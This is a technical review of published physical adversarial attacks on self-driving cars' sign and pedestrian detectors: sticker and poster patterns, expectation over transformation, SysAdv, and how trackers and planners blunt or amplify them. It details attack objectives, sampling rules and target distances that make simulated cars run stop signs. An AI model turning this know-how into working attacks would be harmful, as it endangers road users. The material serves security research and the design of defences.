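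Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, call the independence assumption too crude for data such as video. They also point out that Wald's limits on the error rates don't depend on it. The limits still hold for correlated frames if the likelihood ratio is calculated correctly for the whole sequence, which is the difficult part.

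The method trains a neural network to estimate the ratio. In the simplest version that allows for correlation, each new frame adds the evidence from the last two frames considered together, minus the evidence from the earlier one alone. If the new frame is a copy of the previous one, the pair contains no more evidence than one frame, so the new frame adds nothing. On three video datasets, including one of human actions and one of attempts to fool face recognition, the method was more accurate than the competing classifiers and used fewer frames.

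The network learns from its training videos how much evidence a second frame adds. If those videos contain no altered signs, it can't learn that a sticker can cause the same mistake in every frame. It will then probably overestimate the evidence from additional frames, and the error rate will exceed the target.

A sticker can also make the test slow. If it fools the classifier in half of the frames, and the frames are independent, a lead of four votes takes 16 frames on average. At 30 mph that is 10.7 m, more than the 8.7 m the budget allows when the sign is detected from 25 m. The final decision is then no better than a coin toss. Wald's test has no built-in time limit, so a car needs to add one.

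### Deciding before a deadline

With a deadline, the value of another frame depends on how many more can follow. *CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026), a draft on deciding early from a stream of data, uses the standard rule for this problem. The system stops if the risk of deciding now is no greater than the penalty for one more observation plus the expected risk after taking it. The calculation starts at the deadline and works backwards.

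Suppose a car has one "stop" reading with a 10% chance of being wrong. If only one more frame fits before the braking point, that frame doesn't help, because it either agrees with the first reading or creates a tie that the car must break by guessing. The overall chance of error stays at 10%. If two more frames fit, a majority vote of the three lowers it to 2.8%. The car should therefore act immediately in the first case, and in the second case wait for the extra frames unless the delay would be too harmful.

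Yu trained one model to handle many deadlines and penalties for waiting. On recordings of engine noise, its combined penalty for errors and waiting was 15.75% lower on average than that of a rival method fitted separately to each setting. The model only matched simple fixed thresholds that Yu had tuned beforehand, so a carefully chosen vote count may be nearly as good as the full calculation.

The calculation should penalize delay before the deadline as well as missing it. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that are rewarded only for reaching the right verdict by a deadline, no matter how early. In one standard case with normally distributed data, the best such test never rejects its starting hypothesis before the deadline. A car built this way would wait until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as it could.

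*Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) uses a penalty for deciding that grows with time. This suits a car better, because each frame of waiting means harder braking, even when there is still enough road to stop. At 30 mph, if the car detects the sign from 25 m away and has a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking after the first frame requires a deceleration of 3.8 m/s². Waiting ten more frames raises that to 5.3 m/s².

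### Acting before the frames agree

A car can respond mildly to the first detections and save the full response for a confirmed sign. The system by Mishra and colleagues does this by outputting a label before locking it. A wrong label shown on a dashboard for a fraction of a second does little harm.

The same idea would work for brakes. Suppose the car slows at 2 m/s² during the ten frames of waiting, then brakes at 6 m/s² once the frames agree. It starts braking hard at a speed 1 m/s lower and needs 2.4 m less road in total, about a third of the consensus distance. Slowing at 3.4 m/s² while waiting would save about 4 m.

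If the sign turns out to be false, a car that slowed at 2 m/s² for half a second has lost about 2 mph, and a driver behind may not notice. Full braking is much more dangerous. When two cars brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by their speed multiplied by the second driver's reaction time, so a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit a car that makes an emergency stop for a false sign. The provisional response also has to stay mild because an attacker can easily trigger it with a single false detection.

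Another compromise is to give near frames more weight. With the Bayes' rule weights from the earlier example, reaching Wald's threshold for a 0.1% error rate takes 18 agreeing distant frames or four close ones. The weighting protects against early misreadings but postpones many decisions until the car is close. Mishra and colleagues go further and discard any detection below a minimum size in pixels. With the example camera, raising such a minimum from 30 to 60 pixels would cut the detection distance from 50 to 25 m. At 30 mph with hard braking, the frames available for a stop sign would fall from 50 to 12.

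A second camera with a telephoto lens extends the range without lowering the standard for each frame. If its focal length is 6,000 pixels, three times that of the example camera, a sign that is 60 pixels wide at 25 m in the ordinary image is just as wide at 75 m in the telephoto image. At 55 mph with hard braking, the car then has 18 frames to spare instead of none. The telephoto view is narrower, however. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 3 m to the side leaves the telephoto view at about 19 m and the ordinary view at about 6 m, so the software has to carry the sign's track from one camera to the other.

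The telephoto camera gives the car more road in which to wait for agreement, but it photographs the same sticker. A pattern that fools the classifier when the sign is 60 pixels wide could work at 75 m through the telephoto lens and again at 25 m through the ordinary one.

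## Can one printed pattern fool the camera from every distance and angle?

Voting across frames helps only if an altered sign stops fooling the camera somewhere along the approach. In July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that this happens. Within about a week, a post on OpenAI's website showed a pattern that kept working when its size and angle changed. Most later attacks on signs build on its method.

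### The dispute of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues used three standard methods to alter photographs of stop signs and tried to make the YOLO detector miss them. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they treated as equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 m, the detector found 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those with the most effective alteration. At 1.5 m, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration no longer made a difference.

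The result at 1.5 m is weak evidence because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered prints there, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance doesn't simply weaken a pattern, because each pattern has a distance at which it works best. When the researchers computed the alteration against a sign classifier, one method produced coarser patterns that worked better from farther away. With these patterns, the detector found 70% as many altered prints as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but only 23% as many at 1.5 m.

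The team also attached larger prints, still smaller than a full-size sign, to a real stop sign and recorded two frames a second while driving towards it. On one drive, the detector labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and "stop sign" in all the others. They concluded that "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm" over the frames would protect a car.

However, they had computed every pattern from a single still image. Their tests showed that an attack that ignores changes of viewpoint fails when they occur. They asked whether someone could compute a pattern for many views at once.

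Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, describes an altered picture of a cat that a network labelled "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by 0.2% brought back the correct label. In the earlier example of a car at 54 km/h, a sign grows by 0.4% between frames at 200 m and by 1.5% at 50 m, so a pattern this fragile would stop working from one frame to the next. Athalye then computed a new alteration over many randomly resized, rotated and shifted copies of the picture, and the network kept giving the wrong label under all of these changes.

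### Averaging over simulated views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation. It searches for the altered image x′ with the highest value of

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

- x is the original image, and x′ is the version the attacker controls.
- t is one simulated view, such as "turn by 10 degrees, shrink by a tenth and darken slightly", and t(x′) is the image that reaches the network.
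- E is the average over views that the program samples at random from T, a range of views chosen by the attacker.
- P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to y, the wrong label the attacker wants.
- d measures how different the altered and original images look in the same view. The researchers used a colour scale on which distances roughly match what people perceive.
- λ sets the price of visible changes. A low λ allows a stronger and more conspicuous pattern.

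At each small step of the search, the program samples new views, calculates how every part of the pattern should change for each view, and averages the results. Changes that help at one size but hurt at another mostly cancel out, while changes that help in most views add up. After many steps, the pattern consists largely of features that work across the whole range T.

The logarithm matters too, because it heavily penalises a view in which the attack fails completely. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in three views and 0.001 in a fourth, and pattern B gives it 0.6 in all four. Pattern A has the higher average probability (0.74 compared with 0.60), but pattern B has the higher average logarithm (−0.51 compared with −1.73), so pattern B wins. The penalty for one failure shrinks as the number of views grows. If pattern A fails in only one view in a hundred, its average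 logarithm rises to −0.08 and it beats pattern B. The method therefore finds patterns that work in most views but doesn't guarantee success in every view.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs this way, and a standard classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photos from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. A printed baseball got its intended label, espresso, in 59 of 100 photos and the correct label in 10.

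These results addressed the doubts about angle much better than those about distance. For the printed objects, the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2. A car approaching a sign at 54 km/h goes from 12 m to 10 m away, the same ratio, in about an eighth of a second. From 50 m to 10 m, the ratio is five. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a stronger alteration, and that the method has no guarantee of working for views outside T. They also fooled a classifier, which doesn't have to find the object first.

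### Stickers on a real stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of averaging to road signs. Its method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), differs from Athalye's in three ways. The views include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, since simulation can miss physical effects. A mask confines the pattern to parts of the sign, so it can pass for graffiti. An extra loss term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

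The researchers tried to make two sign classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One classifier was trained on American signs and the other on German signs plus American stop signs. The researchers photographed altered signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 m) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A full poster and a set of abstract stickers each fooled the American classifier from all 15 positions, and stickers that looked like written graffiti fooled it from 10. Abstract stickers fooled the German classifier from 12.

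Those positions cover less of a car's approach to the sign than the full ranges of distance and angle would. The researchers tested 45 and 60 degrees only at 5 feet, and 25 feet and beyond only from straight ahead. All 15 positions are also within 15 m of the sign, the distance a car needs to brake hard from 30 mph.

The drive-by tests come closer to a real approach. The researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car traveling at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away and continuing until the car had passed it, and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded against the American classifier in every sampled frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of frames against the American classifier and 87.5% against the German one. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to sample frames like this and take a majority vote. If the frames were independent, an attack that succeeded in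 84.8% of them would win a five-frame vote 97% of the time.

But the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand, and the classifier received every crop at 32 × 32 pixels. Resizing removes most of the change in scale that was supposed to defeat the attack. With the example camera from earlier, a sign is 32 pixels wide at 47 m, and resizing shrinks every closer view to that size.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 images and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly, and the team suspected that this variation disrupts the pattern.

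They also went too far in claiming that no application needs to classify closely cropped signs. The recogniser that Mishra and colleagues built sends each detected box, plus a margin, to a separate classifier. The detector still finds the sign, which helps an attacker against this design. The most relevant figures for it come from a further test in which Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with partly random ones. With the sticker on the sign, the American classifier still gave the intended speed limit in 70% of images and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. The German classifier did so in 60% and 100%.

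### Fooling the detector itself

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published patterns that did fool detectors. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used 12 of the videos to compute patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across frames. A tiny change could hide a sign in one frame, but a pattern that worked across all frames had to alter the sign heavily.

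When the researchers pasted three such patterns into video frames digitally, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames (5%). When they printed the patterns and drove past them, it found the sign in 285 of 595 frames (48%). Only one of the printed patterns, by far the most extreme, had a clear effect. The table adds up the counts for that pattern over two brightness levels and two backgrounds.

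| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 48 of 85 frames (56%) | 14 of 89 frames (16%) |
| Medium | 40 of 51 frames (78%) | 8 of 51 frames (16%) |
| Near | 63 of 69 frames (91%) | 56 of 69 frames (81%) |

The ordinary sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, so the pattern was probably more effective than the table suggests. The pattern hid the sign well at far and medium range but poorly up close. A vote over the whole approach could still come out as "stop" because of the near frames, but those frames would come too late for a car that has to start braking earlier.

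In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a version of RP2 adapted to detectors fooled YOLO outdoors in 72.5% of frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. Used as a transfer attack, the poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) computed patterns directly against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes many overlapping regions of different sizes that might contain an object, then labels each one. A pattern that fools the detector in one region can fail in the next, so the method averages the classification error over all proposed regions in a view, and then over simulated views. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

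The team wanted the detector to report a person or a sports ball, which are fairly close to a stop sign in size and shape. The choice of wrong label affects the range of the attack. The detector could recognise a kite when it was small in the image but not a truck, so a stop sign disguised as a truck would stop fooling it at a distance. For each attack, the team made a subtle version and a more conspicuous, more robust one. They photographed the signs indoors from various distances and angles and filmed them from a moving car, and they report that the detector consistently mislabelled them in the drive-by tests. They had full access to the detector and left open whether the method would work without it.

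### One pattern for near, another for far

In the July 2017 experiments, fine patterns worked up close and a coarse one worked better from farther away. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) combines the two by nesting a small pattern inside a larger one. With the example camera, a pattern 75 cm wide is 30 pixels wide at 50 m, and an inner pattern 15 cm wide is 30 pixels wide at 10 m. The design could work because the detector receives a pattern of about the same size at both distances.

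The attack is most difficult at middle distances. At 25 m, the outer pattern is 60 pixels wide and the inner one only 12. If neither fools the detector at these sizes, it reads the sign correctly for several metres of road, which may be enough for a tracker to confirm the sign.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead trained one pattern on a wider range of views. They blurred the simulated views to imitate a shaking camera and reduced their resolution to imitate distance. The sign took up between a tenth and half of the image's width in 80% of views, and between a hundredth and a tenth in the other 20%. Training on small signs made the pattern more effective from far away, but also made it harder to find a pattern that worked.

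In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from the example camera, the larger sizes correspond to distances of about 1.6 to 8 m and the smaller ones to 8 to 78 m. By this estimate, in four out of five simulated views a car going 30 mph would be too close to stop before reaching the sign.

The tests were much larger than the earlier ones. Their more than 1,000 video clips and 100,000 frames covered distances from 1 to 30 m, angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, and sunny, cloudy and night-time conditions. Jia and colleagues report that the patterns worked against the detector YOLOv5 across these conditions and carried over to other detectors, and that two types of attack also fooled a 2021 production car. They criticise an earlier attack for its range of only 5 m, which a moving car covers in less than half a second. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 m in 2.2 seconds. With hard braking and a delay of 0.1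 seconds, only the first second, or about 20 frames, can influence whether it stops in time.

### A sign that changes with the viewing angle

*DARTS* (2018) took the opposite approach from the designs above and proposed lenticular signs, whose ribbed plastic surface shows different images from different angles, like some postcards. A driver and a camera look at the sign from slightly different positions, so the driver could see a normal sign while the camera photographs another one.

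A pattern that relies on the camera and the driver seeing the sign from different angles is hard to keep working as the car approaches. Suppose the camera passes 3 m to the side of the sign and the driver sits 40 cm farther to that side. At 50 m, the camera sees the sign at an angle of 3.4 degrees and the driver sees it at 3.9 degrees. Once the car is 6 m closer, the camera sees the sign at 3.9 degrees, the angle the driver had at 50 m. At 54 km/h, that takes 0.4 seconds, or eight frames at 20 frames per second.

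The camera photographs nearly everything the driver sees, a fraction of a second later. If the print looks like a stop sign to the driver throughout the approach, the camera soon photographs a stop sign too. This attack will therefore almost inevitably produce frames that disagree, unless it only has to fool the car briefly.

### The attacks of late 2025

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) introduces DiffSign, an appearing attack in which an image generator draws something that resembles a logo or a piece of street art. The attack steers the drawing until sign detectors report a traffic sign. A cropping step keeps the search focused on the object instead of the background. A separate model scores how well the image matches a text, which guides the picture towards the intended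 content. A reference picture or a written description can set the style.

Physical tests of the attack varied the distance, angle, lighting and type of sign. The average success rate was 83.3%, about 3.6 times that of an earlier attack that used an image generator and 4.9 times that of an older attack that adjusts individual pixels. The patterns also transferred to seven recognition models and two commercial systems.

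Such tests can also easily mislead when applied to the earlier generator attack. In a user study, 68% of participants took its patterns for real traffic signs, so the detector was largely correct to report a sign. Ma and colleagues designed their text guidance to remove features such as readable lettering. Generators also depend on their training pictures. In one comparison, success fell from 82.2% for stop signs to 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which the generator had not learned. The style controls are meant to close that gap.

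Ma and colleagues also found that attacks made with a generator need fewer rounds of expectation over transformation to become robust. This may be because a generator builds pictures from large shapes and areas of colour, which change less with distance than fine noise does.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) moved the pattern to the edge of the sign. Drivers notice stickers over the number or the arrow, so the method leaves the middle of the sign clear. A neural network produces a patch that follows the sign's outline, and it is trained both to fool the classifier and to match the sign's colour and texture.

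The best success rate was 90%. Ji and colleagues printed the patches and photographed them outdoors from different distances and angles, and they report consistent results and some transfer to other models. But they attacked classifiers, which receive an image of the sign after another component has found it. A narrow border also covers few pixels at long range. With the example camera, a 5 cm border is 10 pixels wide at 10 m and 2 pixels wide at 50 m.

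### What makes a pattern fail

The camera captures less detail from a sign that is farther away. With the example camera, one pixel covers 2.5 cm of the sign at 50 m and 5 cm at 100 m, and the camera blends any finer detail into its surroundings. The sign fills about 22,500 pixels at 10 m and 900 at 50 m. If the software shrinks the image to a third of its width before searching it, each pixel covers three times as many centimeters of the sign.

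Hiding attacks are easier far away, where the camera captures less detail and detectors often miss ordinary signs too. Appearing attacks usually don't work until the car is closer, because the detector needs enough pixels to report a sign at all.

Printing changes a pattern's colours. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in commercial 3D prints, so their simulation varied the strength of each colour by up to 30% in either direction. Lighting also changes the colours, and the simulation varied the brightness from half to double.

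The background also affects detection. In the December 2017 tests by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the brighter version of the most extreme pattern in none of 7 near frames against trees and in 22 of 24 against the sky. Chen and colleagues objected that poor contrast with the background made that sign hard to see even for people. This, rather than the pattern's effect on the network, may explain part of its success in evading detection.

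Viewing angle matters less than the tests suggest. On a straight road with the sign 3 m to the side, the angle exceeds 17 degrees only in the last 10 m and reaches 60 degrees less than 2 m from the sign. Wide angles matter mostly on bends and during turns or lane changes.

The gap between simulated and real views still limits these patterns. In the same December 2017 tests, the detector found the sign in 5% of the digitally altered frames and 48% of the frames with printed signs. The researchers suspect that the camera's sensor, viewing conditions, printing errors and lighting caused the difference. Using real photographs, as RP2 does, and simulating blur, as Jia and colleagues do, narrow the gap, but neither can cover every condition in which a car will encounter the sign.

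### Success on average and success without a break

Most of these results are shares of images. Athalye and colleagues counted photographs, while Eykholt and colleagues and the Illinois team counted video frames. These shares combine all distances and don't show the order in which the failures occurred, which matters to a tracker as much as to a vote.

Suppose a hiding attack works in 72 of 100 frames, close to the outdoor poster's success rate against YOLO. With Apollo's settings, the tracker confirms a sign after four detections in a row.

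| Where the 28 detections fall | Does the tracker confirm the sign? |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly, about every fourth frame | Never |
| At random, with a 28% chance in each frame | In about 36% of approaches |
| All in the last 28 frames | Always, at frame 76 |

The sign is hidden in the same share of frames in each case, but in the last case the car may already be too close to stop by the time the tracker confirms the sign. The Illinois counts resemble that case because most detections happened close to the sign. Wang and colleagues later measured such attacks on systems with a tracker and a planner.

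Expectation over transformation optimizes for average success without giving extra weight to consecutive successes. That suits an appearing attack, because the four detections it needs take up only 3 m of road at 54 km/h, so the phantom sign only has to work in a narrow range of distances. A hiding attack has to keep the tracker from confirming the sign over 84 m of road if the car can read signs from 100 m and needs to start braking 16 m before the stop sign.

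## Do the attacks survive a tracker and a planner?

An attack that fools most frames can still fail against a car, because the tracker and the planner respond to the whole sequence of detections. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues ran published attacks that hide stop signs against a simulated car and counted how often it crossed the stop line. By their per-frame measure, the strongest attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, yet the car stopped in every run. They then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, and the car ran the stop sign in 43 of 60 runs.

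### Replaying filmed detections in a simulator

The researchers chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors: RP2 for YOLOv2, the nested pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the pattern by Jia and colleagues for YOLOv5. They also tested the Jia pattern on YOLOv3. None of the original teams could supply source code, so the researchers rebuilt two attacks and printed the nested pattern from images its designers shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of outdoor frames, close to the 63.5% its designers had reported.

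They mounted full-size prints at the roadside and filmed both the prints and the ordinary sign from 45 m away down to 4 m. They split this distance into nine bands, most 5 m long, and recorded at least 400 frames in each. This gave a detection rate for each detector in each band, with and without the attack.

The SVL simulator reproduced streets in San Francisco and supplied the true position of the stop sign in each frame. The software dropped these detections at random, at a rate that depended on the car's distance from the sign. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the filmed frames in a distance band, the software dropped 60% of the detections in that band. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed controller. The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times per setting from random starting positions.

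### What the 71.2% measures

No attack caused a violation. *SoK*, a 2022 study by an overlapping team, had found much the same in simulation. There, RP2 and the nested pattern caused no violations at any speed, and ShapeShifter worked only at 10 mph, failing from 15 to 30 mph.

The published per-frame rates are plain averages over the nine distance bands. They count every missed sign as a success for the attack, including signs too far away for the detector to pick up. The third column below gives the same average for recordings of the ordinary sign.

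| Detector and attack | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, nested pattern | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, Jia pattern | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, Jia pattern | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, nested pattern | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

RP2 raised the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign by less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign more often than the ordinary one (76.2% of frames compared with 71.3%).

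The zeros also need a qualification. The researchers list no violations for YOLOv2 at any of the three speeds, even with an ordinary sign. But a car that brakes at 6.0 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv2 found no sign beyond 20 m. Their later results include only settings in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The finding is most reliable for the remaining settings.

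### Why the car stopped

The tracker had confirmed the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 m at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the sign bearing the nested pattern in 90.4% of frames, so it missed too few frames for the tracker to lose the sign.

The table shows how often YOLOv5 found the sign at each distance. The last column anticipates the redesigned attack, which the researchers call SysAdv.

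| Distance | Ordinary sign | Jia pattern | Jia pattern with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original pattern was effective beyond 30 m, but the car did not need to see the sign that early. Even at 35 mph, it could wait until it was 20 m away and then brake hard, and by that point YOLOv5 was detecting the sign in almost nine frames out of ten.

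### SysAdv: computing the pattern for the distances that matter

SysAdv changes two choices made when optimising a pattern over many simulated views, so it can be added to existing attacks, whatever else they optimise.

The original attacks drew the size of the sign in the image evenly from a range. To match a real approach, in which small views far outnumber large ones, SysAdv draws each size sᵢ with probability

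p(sᵢ) = (1/sᵢ²) / Σ (1/sₖ²)

where the sum runs over all the sizes in the range. This amounts to choosing distances evenly along the road. Take the earlier example camera and sizes from 30 to 150 pixels, which correspond to distances from 50 m down to 10 m. Drawing sizes evenly puts a quarter of the training views between 30 and 60 pixels, or 25 to 50 m from the sign. With the new rule, 62.5% of the views fall there, the same share as that stretch has of the road.

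SysAdv also limits the range of sign sizes in the image. The range runs from the car's minimum braking distance to the distance at which the detector just begins to find an ordinary sign. The researchers converted these distances into pixels by projecting a sign's corners into images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

An effective pattern is easier to find for a narrower range of sign sizes, because it has to work for fewer views. In a purely simulated test of RP2, patterns computed for signs of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for a range of 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range pattern hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 m, where the car was too close to stop in time, but in none at 10 to 15 m.

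### How large is "around 70%"?

The next table gives the violation rates with SysAdv. The original attacks caused no violations in these settings. A dash marks a setting that the researchers left out.

| Speed | RP2, YOLOv2 | Jia pattern, YOLOv3 | Jia pattern, YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 mph | – | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph | – | – | 100% |

The six rates average 72%, which the researchers describe as an increase of around 70%. This increase is in percentage points, since a relative increase from a starting rate of zero is undefined.

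SysAdv reportedly raised the per-frame success rate from 55% to 74% overall, a relative increase of 33%, and from 31% to 69% at the distances that determine braking, a relative increase of 122%.

Each of the two changes had a much smaller effect alone. The new size distribution produced an average violation rate of 20%, and the limited range produced 28%.

The attack worked better at higher speed because the car must detect the sign from farther away, where the pattern hides it best. At 35 mph the pattern only has to hide the sign beyond 20 m, and YOLOv5 missed it in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m. At 25 mph the pattern has to hide the sign down to 10 m, but YOLOv5 found it in 95.7% of frames between 10 and 15 m. SysAdv at first caused no violations at 25 mph. After the researchers added a term that favours smooth patterns, one run in ten ended in a violation. The smoother pattern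 was worse at 20 to 25 m, where it hid the sign in 23.8% of frames instead of 93.4%.

### Other trackers, gentler brakes and pedestrians

The researchers repeated the test at 35 mph with the Jia pattern on YOLOv5, using the three tracker settings described earlier and two braking strengths.

| Frames to confirm / delete | Braking | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 6 (Apollo) | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
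| 4 / 6 (Apollo) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| 3 / 5 (Autoware) | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| 3 / 5 (Autoware) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| 4 / 40 (research tracker) | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |
| 4 / 40 (research tracker) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The original attack did cause violations when the car braked gently, so the claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system holds only for a car that brakes hard. It is less clear how many of those violations the attack caused. A car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv5 found even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, so the car may have run some ordinary signs too. The researchers give no violation rate for an ordinary sign in this test. YOLOv5 never found the altered sign beyond 35 m, so the simulated car must also have braked harder than 3.4 m/s² in some runs, or every run with that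 sign would have ended in a violation.

At 35 mph, the research tracker keeps a sign in memory for 31 m of road after losing it, but SysAdv still succeeded in every run against this tracker. This suggests that SysAdv works mainly by preventing the tracker from confirming the sign at all, in which case keeping lost signs in memory longer doesn't help.

The researchers applied the same two changes to a T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector, adding the patterns digitally to recorded video instead of printing them. The collision rate, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, rose from 47% to 82%. The original shirt already caused collisions in every run at 30 and 35 mph with YOLOv2, so the finding that per-frame attacks fail against the whole system applies to stop signs and the particular patterns tested, not to hiding attacks in general.

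### Dropping detections at random

The simulator decided independently for each frame whether to drop the detection. Real misses tend to come in runs, because successive frames are alike. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives an example of a detector losing a car ahead for three time steps and then finding it again. The paper replaces independent misses with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a detection depends on whether the detector found the object in the previous frame. *PEM* (2023) uses the same kind of model to generate perception errors for virtual tests of cars.

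Misses in a row matter because trackers count consecutive frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a safety example with a stopped car ahead. It assumes a tracker that loses the car after nine misses in a row, and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

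The effect on the stop-sign results depends on how the attack defeats the tracker. Suppose a car at 30 mph captures 20 frames a second, which gives it seven frames in the last 5 m before its braking point. With Apollo's settings, the car can miss the sign because the tracker never confirms it, or because the tracker loses it after confirming it earlier. The table compares independent frames with frames in which the rarer outcome, a detection or a miss, comes in runs of ten frames on average.

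| Frames in which the attack hides the sign | Never confirmed, independent | Never confirmed, runs | Confirmed then lost, independent | Confirmed then lost, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 0.0002% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 84% | 53% | 2.3% | 32% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 91% | 58% | 86% |

Runs of detections make it easier for the tracker to confirm a sign, and runs of misses make it more likely to lose one. Dropping detections at random breaks up these runs, so it overstates the effect of attacks that prevent confirmation and understates that of attacks that make the tracker lose a sign it has already found.

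SysAdv belongs mostly to the former group, so its violation rates are probably too high. With YOLOv5 at 30 mph, it hid the sign in 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance that the tracker never gets four detections in a row in that range would be 81%, and the simulation produced violations in 80% of runs. If misses came in streaks averaging ten frames, the chance would be 49%. With YOLOv3 at the same speed, where SysAdv hid the sign in 94% of frames, such streaks would lower the chance only from nearly 100% to 94%.

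The zero violation rates for the original attacks are probably too low. The detectors missed few of the altered signs just before the braking point, so with misses independent from frame to frame, a confirmed track almost never disappeared. If the misses had clustered in consecutive frames, the car might have run the sign in a few percent of approaches. Ten runs could easily fail to show this, since zero violations in ten are compatible with a true rate as high as 26% (95% upper limit).

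Three other features of the replay affect the result:

- The same detection rates applied to every run, whereas a real sticker may work throughout one approach and fail throughout the next.
- The simulator supplied perfect positions for the detections it kept. Real boxes jump about from frame to frame, and a tracker may fail to link them, which would make confirmation harder and help the attacker.
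- The rates came from slow filming or many passes. A car at 30 mph records about seven frames in 5 m, and the researchers recorded at least 400. Their frames probably had little of the blur that comes with speed.

Replaying the filmed detections in their original order would keep the runs, but the researchers would first have to drop some of the detections to match the car's speed.

### Later tests, 2024 to 2026

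Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) announced a plan to test on a real car-sized chassis in a poster about their early results, *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*. The 2023 study doesn't include that test, and its limitations section describes the effect on real driving systems as unclear. The attacks also assumed full knowledge of the detector.

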